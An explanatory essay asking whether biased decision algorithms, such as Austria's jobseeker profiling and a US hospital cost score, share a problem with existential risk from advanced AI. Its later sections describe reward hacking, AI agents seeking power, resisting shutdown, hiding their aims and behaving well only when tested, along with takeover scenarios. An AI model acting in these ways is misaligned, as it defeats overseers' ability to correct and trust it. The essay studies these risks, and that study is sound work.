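# Near-Term Risks from Decision Algorithms and Existential Risk from Advanced AI: One Problem or Two?

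## What the two risks are, and what it would mean for them to be one problem

Decision algorithms are procedures that turn information about a case into a decision, or into a score used to make one. Lenders use them to price loans, courts to set bail, insurers to choose customers and employment offices to ration training. Some are biased and others are just wrong. The people they affect often lack *recourse*, a practical way to contest a decision and have it corrected.

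A different worry, held by some researchers, is that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive work. Some researchers see a biased loan score and a machine that destroys humanity as the same kind of failure at different scales. Others think the resemblance is superficial, and that the two problems differ in their causes, in the evidence for them and in what anyone could do about them.

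### From data to decision

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that experts have no agreed definition of algorithmic decision-making, and gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after a system has assessed the customer's creditworthiness. The broad definition in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) covers this case, because it includes automated processes that only produce information on which a person then relies, as well as those that produce the decision itself.

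An Austrian system shows the steps. In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced that it would sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the system's design from technical and policy documents.

The inputs were records that the AMS already held: what jobseekers reported when they registered, plus social-security data on past jobs. The developers reduced each person to a short set of categories, among them gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, sector, regional labour market and four years of work history. They then used logistic regression, an old statistical method, to give each category a weight that reflected how people in it had fared before. To score a person, the system added up the weights and converted the total *s* into a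 number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One score estimated the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, another the chance of at least 180 days within two years. (The full system had 96 models, for two time spans, four populations and twelve points in a spell of unemployment.)

Jobseekers with a short-term score of 66% or more went into group A, those with a long-term score of 25% or less went into group C, and everyone else went into group B. Group B was to get most of the support, because the AMS reasoned that people in group A would find work anyway and that expensive programmes did little for either A or C.

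The regression did not require that last step. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes a prediction from the decision rule applied to it. Here, the same scores could have been used with the opposite rule, giving the most help to the people with the worst prospects.

Bias and error can get in at four places.

The data carry the past with them. Women had done worse on the Austrian labour market, and the developers' illustrative model gave "female" a weight of −0.14. The AMS defended this as the "harsh reality" of the market. Suppose the long-term model had the same weight. A man whose weights total −1.0 scores 27% and lands in group B; a woman with an otherwise identical record totals −1.14, scores 24%, and lands in group C. (At the upper cut-off the same weight would work in her favour, by keeping her out of group A.)

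An algorithm may be built to predict the wrong quantity. The AMS wanted to spend its training money where it would do the most good, but the regression predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from help. Past records are a poor guide to who would benefit, because they only show what happened under the decisions the office actually made. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes this problem in general terms.

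The threshold turns a small difference in score into a large difference in treatment. Allhutter and colleagues also found two accounts of how the cut-offs were chosen. The developers first wrote that they had chosen them to maximise the model's combined success at identifying jobseekers who later found work and those who did not. The AMS later said it had chosen them so that most errors would fall in group B, where a mistake harms a jobseeker least.

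Finally, the effect of the score depends on how caseworkers use it. If they follow it, people in group C get less help and stay out of work longer, and the next round of data seems to confirm the score. If they overrule it, this feedback loop weakens. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a court found it lawful five years later because caseworkers kept full authority to override it. By then the AMS had already had to delete the data and the project was over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

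Allhutter and colleagues call the algorithm machine learning, but whether it counts as AI is less clear under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission counts learning from labelled past cases as an AI technique, yet it lists logistic regression among established methods that it excludes from the definition, partly because people have used them for many years. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called that reasoning bizarre in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*.

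Some harmful decision algorithms involve no machine intelligence. American doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that uses a blood measurement (creatinine), age and sex. A patient whose estimate falls to about 20 millilitres per minute can start to build up waiting time for a transplant, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. An adjustment for Black patients made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test, age and sex, according to the US transplant registry (SRTR 2024). The national transplant network prohibited the adjustment in July 2022 and began to backdate waiting times in January 2023. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, which added a median of 1.7 years, according to a study reported in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*.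 Anyone with a calculator can apply the formula, so a theory that traces such harms to machine intelligence has to explain how they can also arise without it.

### Advanced AI, existential risk and alignment

The full definition of advanced AI includes planning and acting over long periods, and much of what follows depends on that part. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

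The best-known argument from one to the other concerns goal-directed agents, which are systems that choose actions over many steps for their expected effect on some outcome. Almost any goal is easier for an agent to reach with more resources and harder to reach if it is switched off. Agents with very different final goals would therefore seek the same means, a thesis known as *instrumental convergence*. A capable enough agent could then come into conflict with people without any malice. The Austrian regression and the kidney formula are not agents of this kind, because each outputs a number and takes no further action.

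Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers, its users or society want. Those three may want different things. The Austrian system, for example, could have been well aligned with a ministry that wanted savings and badly aligned with a jobseeker in group C. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the usual definition omits the most important part, which is whose values count. He applies the word to present-day systems such as predictive policing, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that calling a biased decision about someone's job or credit a "misalignment" can be a euphemism.

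Both literatures rely on the idea of a *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what people want. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the proxies behind eight widely discussed systems. The risk tool COMPAS predicts re-arrest or a missed court date instead of pretrial risk. The lender Upstart predicts repayment or future salary instead of creditworthiness. ImpactPro, which hospitals use to pick patients for extra care, predicts healthcare costs instead of medical need, and these costs tend to be low for people who struggle to get treatment.

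Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, the calls get shorter and customers ring back with the same complaint. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras.

Goodhart's law is easy to confuse with a proxy that was bad from the start. Healthcare cost was a poor proxy for need before anybody tried to exploit it, whereas the cobra count was a decent measure until there was a bounty. The difference matters more with greater *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for options that score well on its objective. A regression that fits a few dozen weights searches very little. A system that tries millions of strategies may find one that scores well on the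 objective as written without doing what its designers meant to reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

### Five senses of "the same problem"

With the terms in place, the claim that the two risks are one problem could mean any of these:

- Same cause: one mechanism, such as a badly chosen proxy objective, lies behind both the unfair score and the catastrophe.
- One leads to the other: present harms make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by wearing down the institutions that would have to stop it. The original causes could be quite different.
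- Same kind of evidence: what researchers learn about one risk tells them something about the other. This is not obvious. Investigators can count the patients whom a formula delayed, but nobody can count past extinctions from AI.
- Same remedies: an audit, a law or a training method that lowers one risk lowers the other as well.
- Same claim on priority: the two deserve money and attention on the same grounds, so anyone persuaded to work on one has an equally good reason to work on the other.

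The two risks could be one problem in one sense and separate problems in another. An earthquake can start a fire, but firefighters cannot prevent earthquakes. Similarly, showing that loan scores and advanced AI both involve faulty proxies would establish at most that the risks share a cause, not that auditing loan scores makes advanced AI any safer. A single law might usefully cover both risks even if they had no cause in common.

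### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People usually sort the two risks by time, with biased algorithms as the "near-term" issue and extinction as the "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels bundle several separate things. One writer whom they cite defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, which are not two ends of one scale. They separate four dimensions:

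- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on issues that are relatively certain and well understood, or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to focus on impacts at every scale, or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

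Each of these is a spectrum, and the paper acknowledges that they are not fully independent, since anyone who looks for very large impacts may have to accept more speculation. Still, actual issues do not consistently fall at the same end of every spectrum.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score wrongly costs a jobseeker a training place | Current | Immediate | Fairly high | Serious for one person |
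| Today's scoring systems entrench inequality for generations | Current | Far in the future | Low | Possibly very large |
| People lose control of an advanced AI within ten years | Much more advanced | Soon, and lasting | Disputed | Extreme |

Only the first of these clearly fits its label. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the entrenched-inequality case and worry that researchers neglect it because it belongs to neither camp. Bristow and colleagues think "long-term" is probably an inaccurate label for loss of control, because failures to control AI may do significant harm within a decade.

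This confusion has led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and treated this as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today.

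Their scheme helps with some of the five senses more than others. The dimension of certainty is relevant to the sense concerning evidence, and extremity is relevant to the one concerning priority. The moral disagreements they discuss alongside the four dimensions also affect priority, because someone who gives priority to the worst off may choose to work on fairness whatever they believe about extinction. But the dimensions describe what researchers choose to study and why, and do not settle whether the two risks share a cause or a remedy.

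### Two fields and four positions

Two research fields study these concerns. AI ethics mainly studies fairness, accountability and present harm, and Bristow and colleagues trace it to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety mainly studies reliability, alignment and catastrophic risk. It grew out of mid-twentieth-century problems of control, and many of its members joined because they were concerned about extinction. Many researchers fit neither field. The split became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and critics replied that its letter neglected harms the industry was already causing. The fields' names don't describe the difference between them well, because biased policing is a safety issue for the people police stop, and concern for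 distant generations is an ethical view.

There are four main positions on whether the two risks are one problem. The first is that they are, because both come from machines pursuing the wrong objective, so a biased score is a small, early case of what advanced AI could do. The second is that existential risk is a separate problem, because it depends on capable, goal-directed agents and a scoring formula is not one. The third is that present harms are the problem to work on, because they are well documented and talk of extinction draws attention away from them. The fourth is that present harms can themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would be *accumulative*, with many smaller harms eroding society's ability to recover, rather than *decisive*, with a single overwhelming event.

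## The view that they are one problem: machines pursuing the wrong objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that AI research rests on a mistake that already does damage and could be fatal once machines become much more capable. The writer Brian Christian reached a similar view in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), after talking to researchers who worked on bias and others who worked on long-term safety.

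### What people want and what the system maximises

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the mistake the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, where winning is the whole objective. But in most of life, nobody can write down everything that matters, so the machine at best pursues an approximation.

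Let U(x) be how good option x really is for people, and V(x) how well x scores on the objective the designers wrote down. The system picks the option with the highest V, which we call x*. People lose the difference between the highest available U and U(x*), which is zero if U and V rank the options in the same order. The harm comes from options with high V and low U.

V can match U on nearly every option and still cause trouble, because the system picks from the top of V's ranking, and the two may disagree there.

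In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian describes some Danish researchers in the 1990s who wanted a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. If they had rewarded it only for arriving, it would have learned nothing until it got there by luck, so they added points for progress along the way. They came back after a long weekend to find it riding in circles as fast as it could. It earned points on the half of each circle that headed towards the destination and lost none on the other half, so it could earn unlimited points without ever arriving. Deducting the same points for riding away would have made every full circle worth zero. Researchers often fix one such loophole only to find another.

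Russell thinks this kind of mistake becomes catastrophic when the machine is highly competent. People supply the faulty objective, so the machine needn't be conscious or invent its own goals. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a capable enough machine to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The Future of Life Institute compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and quotes Russell on the danger of "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives".

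Russell's diagnosis covers even a loan score. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that statisticians who minimise a loss function and economists who maximise profit or welfare use the same standard model. It also cites a comparison between uncontrollable AI and fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. On this view, the fault lies in the fixed objective, and the machine's intelligence affects how much damage follows.

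Christian draws the link to biased scores more directly. He told Wiblin and Harris that he began the book with a hunch that work on fairness and technical work on AI safety were "part of the same project", because both try to make machine-learning systems do what people want. He meant this to cover a parole classifier with six parameters as well as a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he discussed it with disagreed. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, agreed, and thought the two problems were close even at a technical level. The two problems also involve some of the same methods. According to Christian, Facebook timed its notifications with the same learning method that DeepMind had used to play Atari games.

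Christian and Russell claim that the two risks have a common cause, the first of the five senses of "the same problem", but neither simply equates them. *Book review: The Alignment Problem*, on the Bayesian Investor Blog, admires Christian's book but finds it hard to tell how serious a threat he thinks unaligned AI is. Russell lists bias among the present concerns about AI, next to surveillance and autonomous weapons, and then says that his own concern is what happens if researchers succeed in building general-purpose AI.

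### A hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of a wrong objective in a working decision algorithm comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and places are limited because they are expensive. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

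Ideally the places would go to the patients who would benefit most, but as with the Austrian jobseekers, that is hard to predict. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developers of this score simplified it again by predicting cost instead of need, because insurance claims record costs well and sicker patients cost more on average.

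The algorithm used one year of a patient's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending for the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received some background information and decided whether to suggest enrolment.

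Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders have to guess why a disparity arises. But the researchers knew this algorithm's inputs and target, and they could compare each score with the patient's bills and medical records for the year it was meant to predict.

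They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score R went on to have the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This roughly holds when Y is cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These costs are close enough that anyone who checked the algorithm against its own target would have passed it.

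The equation fails when Y is illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Cost is a misleading measure of need because it also depends on the care people get. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why, but they point to research on transport, work and childcare, on mistrust of the health system, and on how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of cost would have carried the same bias.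 Average costs would not have revealed it, because Black patients were so much sicker that their care cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

There are two very different estimates of what happens when the target changes. For the better-known one, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation made swaps only in that direction, and it used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm has as data in advance. The result therefore measures the size of the gap better than it predicts what a new algorithm would achieve.

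The researchers trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions modestly reduced the top group's share of all costs, from 16.5% to 12.1%, and raised its share of active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%.

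In terms of U and V, the case lines up with Russell's feared machine like this:

| | The hospital score | Russell's capable machine |
|---|---|---|
| U, what people want | Extra care for those who would benefit most | Everything people value, most of it unwritten |
| V, what the system pursues | Medical spending next year | A fixed objective that people wrote down |
| Why people settled for V | Claims data record it, and it tracks need on average | Nobody can state U completely |
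| How V gets maximised | The hospital takes the highest scores | The machine plans and acts |
| High V, low U | A healthier patient with expensive care gets a place | The machine meets its objective at people's expense |
| Low V, high U | A sicker patient with cheaper care misses out | The machine passes over outcomes that people would prefer |

The fit is good, with a few qualifications. The algorithm only minimised its error in predicting spending; the hospital did the maximising when it admitted patients from the top of the list. The researchers never observed U either, but counted chronic conditions, a much closer proxy. The fourth row of the table also contains a real difference, which defenders of the second position consider decisive.

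### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He sets out three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

He makes this precise with what he calls an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both do better when the person's payoff is higher, but only the person knows what that payoff is. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff the person might have and revises those probabilities as it watches the person choose, ask, command or object.

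The main attraction is that such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks has a 75% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 25% chance of being worth −20. If it just acts, the expected value is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and leaves the switch to the person, the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. In general

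E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so waiting is never worse. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and this is why Russell wants the uncertainty. (The sum assumes that the person knows what is good for them and acts on it.)

This might have helped the hospital in one respect. Christian described to Wiblin and Harris a related idea, inverse reward design, in which a system treats even an explicit objective as evidence of what its designers want, and checks with them when it meets a situation they may not have had in mind. Because the claims data included diagnoses, a system built this way could have noticed that patients with similar predicted costs had very different amounts of illness, and asked the hospital whether it cared about cost or illness.

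Beyond that, the remedy has problems, starting with the third principle. Medical bills are a record of human behaviour, and they contain the bias. A machine could just as well infer from them that the health system cares less about Black patients. Russell knows that behaviour doesn't always reflect preferences, and gives the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess and concludes that they wanted to lose. To avoid the same kind of error here, the machine would need a good theory of which differences in spending reflect what people want and which reflect obstacles to care.

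The algorithm would not have learned much from the doctors' decisions either. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients predicted to be sickest at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

Another question is whose preferences the machine should learn. One aim of the programme was to save money, so for an insurer the cost target was partly right. Russell says the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers all bear on a medical decision, and he treats how to combine them as an open question. The basic assistance game has only one human and one robot. Christian thinks theoretical papers of this kind describe a hobbyist who builds an AI in a garage, whereas most people use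 systems that a company owns and can withdraw. The patients in this study were even further removed from the system than those users, because the hospital used the score.

The machine also has to start with the right set of possibilities about what people value. *Book Review: Human Compatible*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which a robot concludes that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when the person actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will lead the robot to the truth if it never considered that weekdays might differ, but if it considers every conceivable pattern, it never learns anything general. Russell admits in the book that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this.

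The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The case supports Russell's diagnosis much better than his remedy, because the new target was as fixed as the old one. You could say that the researchers did by hand what Russell wants machines to do, since they treated the stated objective as a clue to the real one and checked whether the two matched. But they had time to check and a company willing to change its product, and Russell is worried about machines that would allow neither the checking nor the change.

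### Harms that have other causes

An obvious objection is that plenty of algorithmic harm has nothing to do with a wrong target. Data can be bad, software can break, and some systems do exactly what their owners want, which is the problem. Sorted by cause, the examples look like this:

| Cause | Example | Was the target wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The hospital score predicted cost instead of illness | Yes |
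| Wrong target | The Austrian employment service predicted who would find work instead of who would benefit from help | Yes |
| Bad data or a bad formula | The kidney formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function | No, kidney function was the right thing to estimate |
| Bad data or a bad formula | Face recognition works less well on women and Black people | No, everyone wanted the correct identification |
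| Broken software | The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon accounting system had shown | No, the accounts were simply wrong |
| Illegitimate purpose | A government tracks its political opponents | No, the system gives its owner what the owner wants |

Defenders of the view could try to count all of these as wrong objectives. A learning system fits itself to the data it has, so if the data are bad, then "fit to these data" is the wrong V. Horizon, the accounting software, had a specification, and whoever wrote its code departed from it. *Book review: The Alignment Problem* describes a thermostat in Christian's book that measured the temperature in the wrong place, which one could call either a misplaced sensor or a misaligned objective. But "wrong objective" would then mean little more than "something went wrong", and it would no longer identify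 what to fix, which was the code in Horizon's case and the target in the case of the hospital score.

The better reply is to concede the bottom four rows and defend the narrower claim that wrong targets are one cause of harm among several, but a common one that the usual precautions don't remove. Obermeyer and colleagues list other examples of wrong targets. Policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which depends on where police look, and hiring algorithms predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices. This can happen even when the records are accurate, the code works and everyone means well. An engineer who looks for errors will find none, because the system is predicting what it was built to predict. Russell expects this sort of fault to remain in a highly capable machine long after its makers have found the ordinary bugs.

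The narrower claim does not cover machines used for illegitimate purposes. In these cases there is no single U, because the government and its opponents want different things, and making machines serve their owners more faithfully will not protect the people those owners mean to harm. Russell accepts this and treats misuse as a separate problem, which he compares to malware. He is not optimistic about enforcement. The theory therefore treats some present harms and the feared catastrophe as one problem, but it offers no particular help with the other harms.

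### Whether present-day alarms weaken the case

Alexander agrees with Russell about superintelligence but worries about how Russell makes the case. *Human Compatible* gets readers to take an unfamiliar danger seriously by starting from ones they already believe in, such as biased algorithms, deepfakes, job losses and radicalisation through social media. It then presents future AI as a more extreme version of the same problems. Alexander thinks that several of these alarms go beyond the evidence, and that people who warn about AI may not be believed when it matters if they endorse every passing panic.

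Russell's favourite present-day example shows that the worry is fair. He argues that social media algorithms maximise clicks by making users more predictable, which pushes them towards extremes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from the book, he says that this has already had "disastrous consequences". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that it "may be contributing" to polarisation. There he cites a magazine article he co-wrote for the claim that the algorithms learn to manipulate people. Alexander mentions studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, although some people had told him that older versions were worse.

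Alexander's partial answer is that the strategy probably works, since the public seldom punishes anyone for having been wrong, but he still finds it distasteful. In the comments, a reader named Zack M. Davis suggests that the distaste is justified because, reputation aside, people need accurate information to make up their own minds, and they don't get it from someone who picks arguments for their effect.

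The best reply is to choose examples by the strength of their evidence, and the hospital study stands up well even against Alexander's doubts about algorithmic bias. He says that the popular examples mostly come down to conflicting definitions of fairness that no algorithm could satisfy at once. But the hospital researchers applied a single definition to a single score, which met it for cost and failed it for illness, and the manufacturer's 84% reduction in bias showed that the score could be improved. He also says that nobody has shown algorithms to be more biased than humans in general. The study doesn't change that, because it never tested doctors who chose patients without the score. Whether or not algorithms are more biased than people, the one-problem view requires that competent developers can optimise the wrong thing without noticing, as they did here.

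However, the social media example is good evidence only that people choose bad objectives. It is almost no evidence that a machine would seize resources or resist being switched off. That claim rests on reasoning about what a very capable system would do with any fixed objective, and it would be no weaker if every claim about social media were false. Alexander makes a similar point with the weather. He thinks runaway warming a century from now is more likely than 75 degrees in San Francisco tomorrow, when the forecast is 59.

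## The view that existential risk is a separate problem

People who hold this view usually accept that a loan score and an advanced AI can both have the wrong objective, but they deny that this explains the existential risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objective leads it to cut one of them off during certain storms. People in that town could be seriously harmed, but Carlsmith says the system "poses no threat to the entire future", because it isn't hacking into more computers or stopping engineers from disconnecting it.

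An AI system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, and would get harder to stop as it succeeded. A plane crash, by contrast, does its damage and ends. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread and can't outsmart the people containing it. Carlsmith thinks people would probably notice and fix other kinds of AI failure before those failures threatened everyone.

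### The argument and its odds

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They use a model of the world to make plans and carry them out. The model is good enough for them to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

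| Premise (by 2070) | Probability in 2021 | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised tools that don't plan may do the work |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
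| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may already have made people careful |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control even after a disaster |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for each premise. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. The total ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones, and he notes that he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it.

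The breakdown is more useful than the total. If the first two premises are true, so that people can build these systems and strongly want to, the other four figures multiply to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can train systems not to seek power, and whether people could recover from a very expensive failure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, is much less hopeful. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't assume that governments fail to act, so the two figures are not directly comparable. MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In Go, for example, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to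 the best.

MIRI also thinks that a system can't be good at long, difficult projects without being goal-directed. Its example is the chess program Stockfish. If an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop trying to win. A system that could complete a large engineering project would need similar persistence, and it would treat people who tried to switch it off or change its goals as obstacles.

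Russell worries that people will write down a bad objective, whereas MIRI thinks developers can't yet reliably give a system any particular objective, because training rewards outward behaviour and developers can only guess what produces it. David Thorstad (2026) criticises the whole argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but he describes an experiment that shows the problem on a small scale. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

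If MIRI is right, the hospital score is a poor model of the danger. Its developers built it to predict cost, and it did, so anyone who knew the target could see the problem. The key collector's designers, by contrast, had chosen a good target, so reading their specification would not have revealed the fault.

### A score and an agent side by side

Together, Carlsmith and MIRI rely on six conditions. A credit or benefit score meets none of them.

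| Condition | A credit or benefit score | An advanced agent, as the argument describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad capability | Estimates one thing, such as the chance of repayment | Outperforms people at tasks that bring power |
| Goal-directed agency | Outputs a number, on which a lender or caseworker acts | Makes plans and carries them out over many steps |
| Awareness of its situation | Has no model of the office that uses it | Can predict what people will do if it misbehaves |
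| Instrumental convergence | Does not apply, because it makes no plans that power could help | Finds resources and continued operation useful for almost any goal |
| Ability to defeat correction | None, though its owner may keep it secret or defend it in court | Could hide its aims, copy itself or resist shutdown |
| Irreversibility | Can ruin a person's life, but society can still withdraw it | Could leave people permanently unable to regain control |

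The last two rows need qualifying. The owners of a score can make it very hard to correct, as jobseekers and patients have found, but this resistance comes from people, and courts and regulators have ways to make people comply. Backdated waiting time also does not help a patient who died on the list, so "irreversible" here has to mean irreversible for humanity, not for an individual.

A system can perform impressively without meeting these conditions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans towards a goal, but it models only the game. It cannot represent the computer it runs on or the people who might unplug it.

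A scoring tool could still become part of a larger system that does meet them. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its strategy with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plans into tasks. None of these systems has to be an agent, but together they plan and act like one. An auditor who checked each system separately could miss this.

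### Why an agent would want power

The argument depends mainly on instrumental convergence. The usual list of convergent goals includes acquiring resources, staying switched on, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and acquiring technology. Carlsmith treats them all as kinds of power, and power is almost by definition whatever helps an agent achieve its goals.

He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. But the agents were very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage them from seizing the equipment.

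Carlsmith treats convergence as a prediction that could be false. The faulty grid system might plan cleverly for its favoured town but never consider taking power, because training had punished every visible attempt to do so. He would welcome this, but he thinks it sounds delicate, since the system would have to understand that power would help, yet consistently ignore this.

Some critics point out that most intelligent people don't try to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith answers that this depends a lot on circumstances. Few people think it worth devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable AI might find many kinds of power that easy to get.

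### Learning from failures

People improve decision algorithms by finding out how they went wrong, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital score. The score did not interfere with their investigation. The discovery came too late for patients who had already missed out on care, but the researchers, the records and the health system were all still there, so later decisions could be better.

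Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might not work with an advanced agent. AI developers can train a system without understanding how it works, whereas engineers understand why a bridge stands up. The agent might also behave well because it knows people are testing it. Even crude systems can do something similar. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to slow the replication of some simulated organisms, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated too fast. The population evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he varied the test to disguise it, the organisms evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, and some of them passed.

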